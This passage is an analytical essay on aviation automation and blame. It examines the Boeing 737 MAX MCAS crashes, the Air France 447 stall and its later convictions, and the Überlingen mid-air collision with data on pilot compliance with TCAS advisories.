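
Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction, Euronews reported. The alerts concerned airspeed, altitude and a possible stall, and none identified MCAS. Because the defect record was incomplete, the pilots also didn't know what the previous crew had learned. Had they known that MCAS does not activate with the flaps extended, they could have kept it off while they looked for a solution.

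Their practical ability is harder to judge. They were strong and quick enough to counter MCAS's trim inputs for several minutes, so a slow first reaction does not explain the crash. But they had to keep doing this while trying to make sense of conflicting instrument readings, which left them less attention for finding the cause. The previous crew shows that pilots could diagnose the fault without knowing about MCAS, but one crew is too few to conclude that most would.

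### Ethiopian 302

Pilots had more information by the time of the second crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway-stabiliser procedure for false angle-of-attack readings. In it, the FAA described the repeated nose-down trim and told crews to set the switches to cut-out and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week reported that regulators in other countries, including Ethiopia, also ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

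The captain had flown 8,122 hours, including 103 on the MAX. The first officer had flown 361 hours in total. The times below come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report and are measured from the first MCAS activation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 16 s before | The left sensor's reading jumps and the captain's stick shaker starts |
| 4 s before | The autopilot disconnects |
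| 0 s | MCAS trims nose down for 9 s, to 2.1 units |
| 14 s | The captain trims nose up for about 2 s, to 2.3 units |
| 22 s | MCAS starts a second time |
| 28 s | The crew trim nose up for 9 s, which cuts MCAS short |
| 38 s | The crew set the switches to cut-out, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 43 s | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 1 min 21 s | The overspeed warning starts |
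| 1 min 49 s | The first officer tries the trim wheel by hand |
| 3 min 11 s | The crew have restored electric power and make two brief nose-up inputs |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS trims nose down for about 5 s, to 1 unit |
| 3 min 44 s | The flight recorders stop |

During these minutes the crew received conflicting warnings. The captain's stick shaker and speed display indicated that the aircraft was flying dangerously slowly. The crew also received a caution about the sensor's heating and ground-proximity warnings not to sink and to pull up. After the overspeed warning began, they had alarms for flying both too slowly and too fast almost until the end.

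The first officer suggested using the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed. They had found the right switches within 38 seconds, despite the distractions. The switches stopped MCAS but did not reverse the trim it had already applied. They also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so the stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units, and the pilots could move it only by turning the trim wheel by hand.

For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kg). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The speed climbed past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried the wheel and reported within seconds that it was not working.

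### Why the trim wheel would not turn

Air pressing on the stabiliser makes the wheel harder to turn at higher speeds. Being out of trim makes it harder still, because the pilots have to pull on the column to stay level, and this puts more load on the stabiliser. Investigators measured the effect in a MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa, as the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020) describes. Moving the stabiliser by one unit took about 15 turns of the wheel. With the stabiliser at 2.5 units, close to its position on the accident flight, they found the following:

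| Speed | Distance out of trim | Turns needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 knots | 4.3 units | 64.5 | Barely moved, less than one turn |
| 250 knots | 3.7 units | 55.5 | Did not move |
| 300 knots | 2.8 units | 42 | Did not move |

If one pilot could not turn the trim wheel, both tried together. On the accident flight, the aircraft was about 2.5 units out of trim at 340 knots, and the first officer would have needed about 40 turns of the wheel to correct it.

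The investigators also tried Boeing's flight-control test rig in Seattle, which measured the force needed to turn the wheel. At 340 knots and in trim, turning it took 21 pounds of force and was already tiring. At 1.5 units out of trim and the same speed, it took between 30 and 40 pounds and needed two hands. The rig could not simulate more than 1.5 units, so the investigators could not measure the force on the accident flight, which must have been higher. The training simulator probably did not exaggerate the difficulty, because its wheel felt easier to turn than the rig's at 340 knots in trim.

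The investigators also tried to return to the airport in the training simulator with the stabiliser at 2.3 units, using only the elevators and manual engine thrust, but failed. One of Boeing's reasons for the "major" rating had been that pilots could return to steady, level flight with the column alone or with stabiliser trim. The Ethiopian crew could no longer move the trim, and the test suggests that they could not have returned to the airport with the column alone.

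The crew had authority over the stabiliser when MCAS first activated, but they could switch MCAS off only by giving up their electric trim. They knew about the cut-out switches, but according to AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews*, Boeing had not indicated that crews might be unable to turn the manual trim wheel. By the time they cut the power, the aircraft was so fast and so far out of trim that they almost certainly could not finish the procedure. Turning the electric trim back on was an understandable attempt to regain control of the stabiliser, but it also turned MCAS back on.

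### Was the existing procedure enough?

In comments submitted in 2022 and quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB wrote that "appropriate crew management of the event" under the existing procedures would have allowed the crew of the Ethiopian flight to recover. The NTSB also objected to the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

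Good evidence supports this view. The runaway-stabiliser procedure includes disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, but the Ethiopian crew left it engaged. The thrust stayed near its take-off setting and the aircraft accelerated, although both pilots remarked on the speed. They also turned the stabiliser power back on, contrary to the FAA's directive.

The crew had also stopped using the electric trim too soon. Their nine seconds of nose-up trim undid about seven seconds of MCAS, or 1.9 units, at roughly 0.2 units a second. At that rate, another 12 seconds or so might have corrected the remaining 2.5 units before they cut power to the trim. AVweb also noted that the crew had moved on before the aircraft was back in trim.

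KNKT, the Indonesian investigator, found that maintenance problems and pilot errors also contributed to the Lion Air crash, along with the aircraft's design and certification (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The aircraft had been fitted with a faulty sensor before its previous flight. KNKT's report named nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the report treated Boeing as the catalyst but found that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors.

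These errors help explain why the aircraft crashed, but they do not show that Boeing could rely on pilots to prevent a crash. A safeguard has to work nearly every time with ordinary crews, including one whose first officer has 361 flight hours. Even on the Lion Air flight that landed safely, MCAS activated several times before the crew used the cut-out switches. The NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

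The design also made some of the Ethiopian crew's mistakes more likely. The false sensor reading lowered the altitude the flight computer was using, so the computer never detected the point at which it should have reduced thrust. The computer later stopped sending valid thrust commands without specifically alerting the crew. To reduce thrust, the crew would also have had to ignore a stick shaker that was warning of a stall. The captain stopped trimming nose up after the ground-proximity alerts stopped, and the end of the alerts may have made him think he had trimmed enough.

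Bad maintenance cannot explain both crashes. The NTSB believes the Ethiopian aircraft lost its sensor vane when it hit something, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian investigators did not include the evidence for this in their final report. If the NTSB is right, a well-maintained aircraft could have faced the same emergency a minute after take-off.

The NTSB's criticism of the crew is compatible with its criticism of Boeing. Its 2019 report examined the certification assumptions, and the NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. A crew may be able to recover from a failure if they do everything right, but too few crews would do so for a manufacturer to depend on it. The Ethiopian investigators went too far if they blamed Boeing alone, as AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports.

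### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

The redesigned MCAS relies much less on pilots. Boeing announced that the system would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so that a pilot could always override it with the control column, and said it was updating the crew manuals and pilot training. The company is now responsible for ensuring that one faulty sensor cannot leave pilots in a long struggle to control the stabiliser, and it has the means to do so.

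The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, and most of them reached beyond the MAX:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany an unwanted control movement, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should require the same of manufacturers for all other airliner types it has certified, and notify foreign regulators.
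- The FAA should develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and then make them part of certification.
- The FAA should set standards for systems that help pilots to see which failure matters most, and then require airliners to have them.

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, a description that fits MCAS. It also requires newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise their actions, although Congress later exempted two MAX variants awaiting approval.

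Establishing how quickly pilots will recognise a system's failures requires trials with the full set of alerts, even when the FAA knows about the system. For a procedure like the one on Ethiopian 302, the trials must continue after the crew find the right switch, until they regain control of the aircraft.

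## Air France 447: the airline, the manufacturer and a crew handed control without warning

Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the two co-pilots at the controls had let the aircraft stall.

The automation on the Airbus A330 was conventional, and it caused the opposite problem to MCAS because it stopped working and left the pilots to fly. They had full authority over the aircraft, so the outcome depended on what they knew and were able to do.

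### How ice removed the autopilot and the stall protection

The A330 calculates its speed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a tube that faces the oncoming air, measures total pressure, and other sensors measure the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. Three heated Pitot probes supply three independent speed systems. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals at high altitude can collect inside a probe faster than its heater can clear them. The measured pressure and the indicated speed then drop, usually for a minute or two.

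The autopilot needs valid data from at least two of the three systems. Without that, it disconnects, and so does the autothrust, which controls the engines.

Losing the speed data also changes how the aircraft responds to its pilots. On the A330, computers turn a pilot's side-stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called a control law. In *normal law*, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. They switch to *alternate law* if the speed readings differ too much, or if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. The pilots then have a stall warning but no stall protection, and the side-stick controls the roll surfaces directly instead of commanding a rate of roll.

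### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying and also standing in for the captain, although he had 807 hours on that type of aircraft and his colleague in the left seat had 4,479.

When the autopilot disconnected, the right-seat pilot said he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick left and back. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. In these conditions, blocked probes also lower the indicated altitude on the two main systems by 300 to 350 feet, so he may have thought the aircraft had descended. Within about ten seconds, he had raised the nose from its cruise angle of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees.

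Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the left-seat pilot said they had lost the speeds, and then that they were in alternate law. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The right-seat pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds and showed 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before the disconnection.

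The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start. It began again at 46 seconds and continued for 54 seconds. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the right-seat pilot applied full thrust and pulled back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By then all three speed displays agreed. The left-seat pilot took control, but his colleague took it back almost at once.

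The captain returned after about a minute and a half. Within seconds the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. It was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning went silent because the computers are designed to ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so this prevents false warnings, but Flight 447's stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below the limit. When the right-seat pilot finally pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. Anyone judging by the sound could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

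Later, both pilots moved their side-sticks at the same time. The recordings ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

### Applying the three conditions

The crew's duty consisted of two actions that an observer could check. They had to hold a safe pitch and thrust when the speed readings failed, and lower the nose when the stall warning sounded.

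They had the authority for both, since alternate law restricts pilots less than normal law does. However, Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the two side-sticks are not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The crew as a whole had full authority, but the pilot who wanted to descend did not manage to use it.

They also had enough information to take the first action. The left-seat pilot had noticed within 11 seconds that the speed readings were lost. The aircraft had been cruising safely at about 2.5 degrees nose-up, so keeping roughly that pitch and the existing thrust would have kept it safe until the readings came back.

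Little in the cockpit helped them see this. The messages covered the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust, and the crew had to work out the cause themselves. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappears when the speed data fail. It returns automatically once two systems are valid again unless the crew switch it off, which this crew did not do.

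For the second action, the crew had 54 seconds of clear warning, then a misleading silence. The A330 does not display the angle of attack directly. BEA noted that pilots learn to regard flying too fast at altitude as a serious danger, although modern airliners are much less vulnerable to it than older designs. A crew that distrusted its speed displays could therefore have feared flying either too fast or too slowly. Still, they could see that they were falling, and the right-seat pilot said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. A pilot who has learned the pattern can recognise a stall from the combination of a high nose and a rapid descent.

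Unlike the busy captain in the taxi example, the crew had time to act, but they needed the skill to use it. *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Paris appeal court's summary of the faults it found, cites experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It was falling through about that height when the warning stopped, some 100 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### Skills that nobody had practised

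Air France had given all three pilots a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in its 2008–2009 training season. The right-seat pilot had completed it only four months before the crash, so the companies' critics cannot say that he had never encountered the problem.

The right-seat pilot had less training in stalls. BEA lists a session on recognising and countering the *approach* to a stall, which he took on the smaller Airbus A320 in 2004. His later courses for the A330 and the related A340 covered only the differences from types he already flew. For the left-seat pilot, BEA lists a session on the shaking that comes before a stall. Neither list includes recovery from a full stall at cruising altitude. The captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet in a simulator while training for an older Airbus around 1990, but he was out of the cockpit when the stall began.

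Pilots have less room for error at high altitude. An A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 (80 per cent of the speed of sound) has an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees below the value that triggers the stall warning.

Airline work gave the pilots few chances to fly by hand. In the previous six months, the right-seat pilot had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he had flown by hand for ten minutes at each, he would have had less than six hours of practice, all of it at low altitude. The left-seat pilot had not landed an A330 for more than two months before this trip, and he flew the outward leg to keep his qualification current.

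Elish cites research showing that skills atrophy when automation takes over. She adds that both co-pilots had flown for long periods only in Airbuses with computerised controls, whereas the captain had flown many types of aircraft. In *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) are more concerned that people build systems too complex for their operators to understand. Alternate law is a good example, because pilots who rarely encounter it have to remember which protections no longer apply.

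Nobody had measured how well these pilots flew by hand before the accident, so the case for skill loss is weaker than it may look. The right-seat pilot had joined Air France's A320 fleet soon after flying school and may never have learned to fly by hand at high altitude. He also held a glider licence, so he had probably practised stalls in a light aircraft. The records fit a gap in training at least as well as a loss of skill. More hand-flying can restore a lost skill, but hand-flying at low altitude would not have taught him how an A330 behaves near its ceiling.

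An airline that used a learned autopilot would face the same problem, and could find it harder to prepare crews for a handover. The A330's computers change control laws under written rules, so an instructor can reproduce the change in a simulator. A learned system might hand over control whenever its camera or sensor data differed too much from its training data, which would be harder to reproduce.

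### What Airbus and Air France knew

Airbus and Air France had years to prepare for a failure that the crew had to handle in minutes. An Associated Press investigation at the time of the crash found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to the AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Air France's own crews had repeatedly run into probe icing in 2008 and 2009.

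Better maintenance would not have prevented the failure. BEA found nothing wrong with the aircraft's maintenance records or with the computers that controlled the probe heating. Ice crystals can exceed the conditions for which the probes are qualified. The remedy was a better probe or a crew prepared for the old one to fail. This aircraft still had the old type. Elish reports that Airbus was beginning to replace the probes, while the Associated Press dates the replacement to after the crash.

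The Cour d'appel de Paris found four faults by Airbus and two by Air France:

| Company | Fault | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Underestimated how serious the failure was and kept its rating at "major" | Rated it "hazardous", which would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft |
| Airbus | Was slow to inform airlines | Used its existing channels to warn them, so that they could improve training |
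| Airbus | Displayed no message explaining the cause | Added one after the first incidents in which all three probes failed |
| Airbus | Had not introduced a stall recovery procedure | Introduced it before the accident |
| Air France | Gave crews no suitable training for this situation | Trained them for probe icing at high altitude |
| Air France | Took too little account of its crews' incidents | Turned their reports into instructions for other pilots |

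Airbus rated this failure "major", the same rating Boeing gave a false MCAS activation. In both cases, the crew's response could determine whether the failure was survivable or catastrophic.

The first pull on the stick came almost immediately, so an explanatory message could hardly have prevented it. Such a message might have led the crew to the right procedure in the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The lack of a stall recovery procedure matters more after that point, because the right-seat pilot had practised avoiding a stall but had no procedure for recovering from one.

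Air France depended on Airbus for technical information, so part of its failure to prepare crews began with the manufacturer. But the airline had its own pilots' reports and, as the deployer, decided what crews practised in the simulator.

### Acquittal, then conviction

French investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, but in 2021 a chamber of the appeal court sent Air France and Airbus to trial for involuntary manslaughter. All three pilots had died, so none of them could become a "liability sink" in that trial.

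The trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France on 17 April 2023. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that the court found the companies imprudent and negligent, but ruled that a certain causal link with the crash had not been proven. It also recognised their civil liability, which concerns compensation rather than punishment.

Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but they appealed against it ten days after the verdict. At the new hearings, they called for both companies to be convicted. Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025) reports that they accused Airbus of underestimating the probe failures and failing to inform crews, and Air France of failing to train and inform its pilots.

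The hearings ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, according to the timeline published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). On 21 May 2026 the court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

Both courts found fault, but they disagreed about cause. The appeal judges held that the trial court had overlooked the chain of events in which the pilots acted, and that each of the six faults had contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the situation that led to the deaths. They rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors had broken that chain.

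The appeal court's account of cause is more convincing. Under Porter and colleagues' definition, a crash can have several causes, which can include both pulling the nose up and sending up a crew unprepared for the failure. Better training is meant to prevent predictable mistakes by unprepared crews, so it is odd to treat such a mistake as excusing the failure to prepare the crew.

The word *certain* is harder to justify. The crew had practised unreliable airspeed, and they heard a stall warning for almost a minute. Nobody can test whether better-trained pilots would have recovered. Other Air France crews had met probe icing in 2008 and 2009 without crashing, which helps the defence because it shows that crews could survive the failure. But those incidents also gave the airline a warning that it did not use well.

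The court went too far in describing the companies as "solely and entirely responsible", words quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). It did not rule out pilot error, yet the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed and nothing could be held against them. That is defensible as a judgement about blame, but as an account of what caused the crash it leaves out the control inputs and the unrecognised stall, which BEA included in its sequence of causes. The left-seat pilot's requests to descend also show that at least one person in the cockpit had worked out part of what the crew needed to do.

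The convictions are not final, because both companies announced that they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and asked for a review of the legal questions.

### Was the crew a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system that the operator only partly controlled. This protects the technology, because people continue to regard it as sound and the operator as at fault. *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an earlier Slate article by the concept's originators, called Air France 447 the clearest example.

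She also argues that American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, while BEA described a combination of factors, including the design of cockpit feedback and the crew's training. In one CNN report, the known problem with the probes appeared only in the second half.

She also sees a cause in certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the handover itself causes the trouble, no component has failed by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. This argument is strong and fits the A330 well, because its computers disconnected the autopilot and changed control laws as their designers intended.

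Elish's definition fits the crew less neatly, because they had full authority over the aircraft. She accepts that they had enough information to react, but argues that the system had in many ways left them unable to act on it properly. They mainly lacked practical ability, so the concept applies only if "limited control" includes pilots who had full use of the controls but had not learned how to recover the aircraft with them.

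The criticism of the pilots was partly justified, because they raised the nose unnecessarily and did not recognise a stall that lasted more than three minutes. Even when an operator has made an error, people can blame them too much for it.

The investigators did not treat the technology as faultless either. BEA's remit excludes assigning blame, but its 41 safety recommendations covered certification, cockpit ergonomics, training and airline oversight, among other subjects. Flying's *The Final Chapter* linked almost all the events behind the crash to crew training and expectations, but airlines largely control those.

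Elish's claim is about public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and not legal liability, so the convictions cannot settle whether she is right. They do show that blame can move back from the crew to the companies, though here it took almost 17 years. The French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, applauded the court but took a more careful position than the court did. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) objected to placing responsibility on the pilots *alone*.

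## Collision avoidance: when controller, pilot and machine give different instructions

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a conventional automated system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and instructs them to climb or descend. Pilots normally have to follow air traffic controllers' instructions, so a TCAS instruction can contradict one already in force. On 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

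### How TCAS selects a manoeuvre

TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. The final report on Überlingen by Germany's accident investigator, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), describes how it works:

1. TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
2. Every second it recalculates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest.
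3. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a *traffic advisory* when 48 seconds remain. The crew hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but do not manoeuvre yet.
4. When 35 seconds remain, it issues a *resolution advisory* if the aircraft would pass too close vertically. The crew hear "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and an instrument marks the required vertical speed in green, usually 1,500 feet a minute.
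5. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.
6. It can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory, and it announces "clear of conflict" at the end.

The pilot has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre and should then accelerate vertically at a quarter of *g*. From level flight, reaching 1,500 feet a minute takes another 3.1 seconds. If the advisory comes 35 seconds before the two aircraft pass, a pilot who does exactly this will have climbed or descended about 700 feet by then. If TCAS strengthens the advisory, the pilot has only 2.5 seconds to react.

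TCAS only issues instructions, and the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly them. The TCAS computers on the two aircraft choose their manoeuvres as a pair, so doing the opposite of an instruction is worse than doing nothing, because it moves the aircraft in the same direction as the other one.

### Überlingen

A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet at night, on crossing paths, and the air traffic control centre in Zurich was handling them.

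| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min 8 s | An alarm warns controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, of the conflict |
| 1 min 43 s | Last moment at which a normal descent instruction would have kept the aircraft properly separated |
| 50 s | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 s | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. Both aircraft begin to descend |
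| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 s | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 s | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's captain had ordered the descent before the controller finished speaking, and the pilot flying pushed the control column forward just as TCAS issued the climb advisory. A co-pilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to "climb". The captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller's second call then cut the discussion short. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

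The Boeing crew responded as TCAS is designed for pilots to respond. They disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds and reached the required rate of descent within 12 seconds. At that rate they would have passed about 700 feet or more below the Tupolev if it had stayed level.

TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew did the opposite of what the system instructed. But the version on both aircraft did so only when they were more than 100 feet apart vertically, and the two aircraft descended at almost the same height. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, later changed the reversal rules.

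### A controller who could not do his job

The controller was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart and had full authority to move either of them. But he lacked much of the information, and most of the time and attention, he needed to do this.

Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest in a lounge. BFU found that the management of the Swiss air navigation service company had known about and tolerated this unofficial practice for years. The remaining controller was doing the work of the radar and planning controllers, and some of the supervisor's work. He was also using a different workstation and radio frequency to handle a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

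Technicians were modifying the computers that night. They had put the radar system into a fallback mode that gave no visual warning of conflicts, and had disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller did not know that this warning was missing, or that an extra system manager was there who could have helped him. The backup telephone was faulty, so he spent time on failed attempts to call Friedrichshafen. Meanwhile, the Karlsruhe controllers tried and failed 11 times to call him. An audible conflict alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

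When he saw the Tupolev descending, the controller thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. BFU concluded that he could not safely carry out the tasks others had given him and those he had taken on. It also found that he had set his priorities badly. His assistant could have made the telephone calls, for example, but he did not think to ask her.

The controller was nevertheless the person closest to the failure, and the deployer, Skyguide, had created an arrangement that left nobody to catch his mistakes. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide received more criticism than anyone else in BFU's report and accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

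### Clear duties that contradicted each other

ICAO's rules already partly addressed conflicts between TCAS and a controller. Once an aircraft departed from its clearance to follow a TCAS resolution advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. When a pilot reported such a manoeuvre, the controller was not to try to change the aircraft's path.

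At Überlingen, the rule relieved the controller of responsibility for separating the two aircraft as soon as the Boeing began its TCAS descent. About five seconds later, he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev crew. He could not know that his duty had changed, because the equipment that automatically sends advisories to controllers' screens was not in use. He depended on a radio call from the Boeing crew, who could not make it earlier because the frequency was busy.

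The rules for pilots were harder to reconcile:

- ICAO's rules of the air made the captain responsible for whatever action would best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on TCAS.
- Its operating procedures described TCAS as an aid, and preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict.
- An attachment to another ICAO document said pilots must avoid manoeuvring opposite to an advisory.
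- The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots not to delay or modify their response to an advisory.
- The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions. It listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation, yet prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

A Tupolev captain could therefore justify obeying the controller with the same manual that an inspector could use to show he had broken the rules. European aviation authorities had said in 1998 that pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but that was only guidance for training.

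The Tupolev's pilots also had less practice than the Boeing's. They had completed a TCAS course and an exercise in a parked aircraft, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS. According to the airline, none of them had ever received a real advisory. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, and their operations manual told them to respond immediately and never to manoeuvre against an advisory.

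The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's descent as an immediate cause of the collision and the incomplete, partly contradictory rules as a systemic one. Both findings are justified. The manual explicitly prohibited the descent, and the co-pilot remembered this or nearly did. But a captain half a minute from a collision should not have to work out which paragraph of a manual overrides another.

### Giving the advisory priority

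BFU argued that TCAS could work only if every crew followed its resolution advisory at once and then told the controller. ICAO adopted that order of priority after the accident. OPSGROUP paraphrases the current rule as requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

This rule takes away some of the pilot's discretion and makes the remaining duty much easier to fulfil. A pilot told to "do whatever will best avert a collision" has to judge what another crew intends. If the instruction is to "fly the green band within five seconds", an observer can check whether the pilot did so, and each crew knows what to expect of the other.

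Even when the rule is clear, a crew may follow the controller instead of the collision-avoidance advisory. In June 2011 an Airbus A319 and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigators' report that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, the investigators attributed the incident to a controller's clearance and to one crew, who first followed the advisory and then returned to the controller's instructions.

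### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, has used radar to measure whether pilots comply with TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could assess 1,032 of them.

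The study used two definitions of compliance. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed time with the speed that TCAS required. Method B allows five seconds for the pilot to react, assumes an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, and counts a change in vertical speed as compliance if it is on course to reach the required speed.

| Response | Method A at 8 s | Method A at 12 s | Method B at 8 s |
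|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% |
| No response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 894 |

The best-known result, 38 per cent, comes from Method A, which is too harsh a test. A pilot in level flight who responds exactly as the standard requires takes 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, so he fails Method A's check at 8 seconds.

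The figure for opposite responses is even more misleading. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), reported that 34 per cent of crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Only 1 per cent of crews changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. Most advisories in the sample told a climbing or descending crew to level off. If the aircraft was still climbing eight seconds later, Method A counted the response as opposite, even if the pilot was already slowing the climb.

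Even by the more lenient method, pilots were following only 30 per cent of climb advisories and 34 per cent of descend advisories after eight seconds. Compliance was lowest among aircraft in level flight, as both aircraft were at Überlingen. Of 38 such crews told to climb or descend, two were following the advisory and 24 had not responded measurably. The group is small, and radar that updates every four seconds can miss the start of a manoeuvre.

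Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance with advisories at high altitude as well as low, although some people in aviation believe that pilots ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can see the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons for the poor compliance.

A simulator experiment gave better evidence of what pilots can do. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), airline pilots flew in busy simulated traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. On average, they complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. The experimenters had urged them to use their best judgement, which may have encouraged some to depart from the advisory. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

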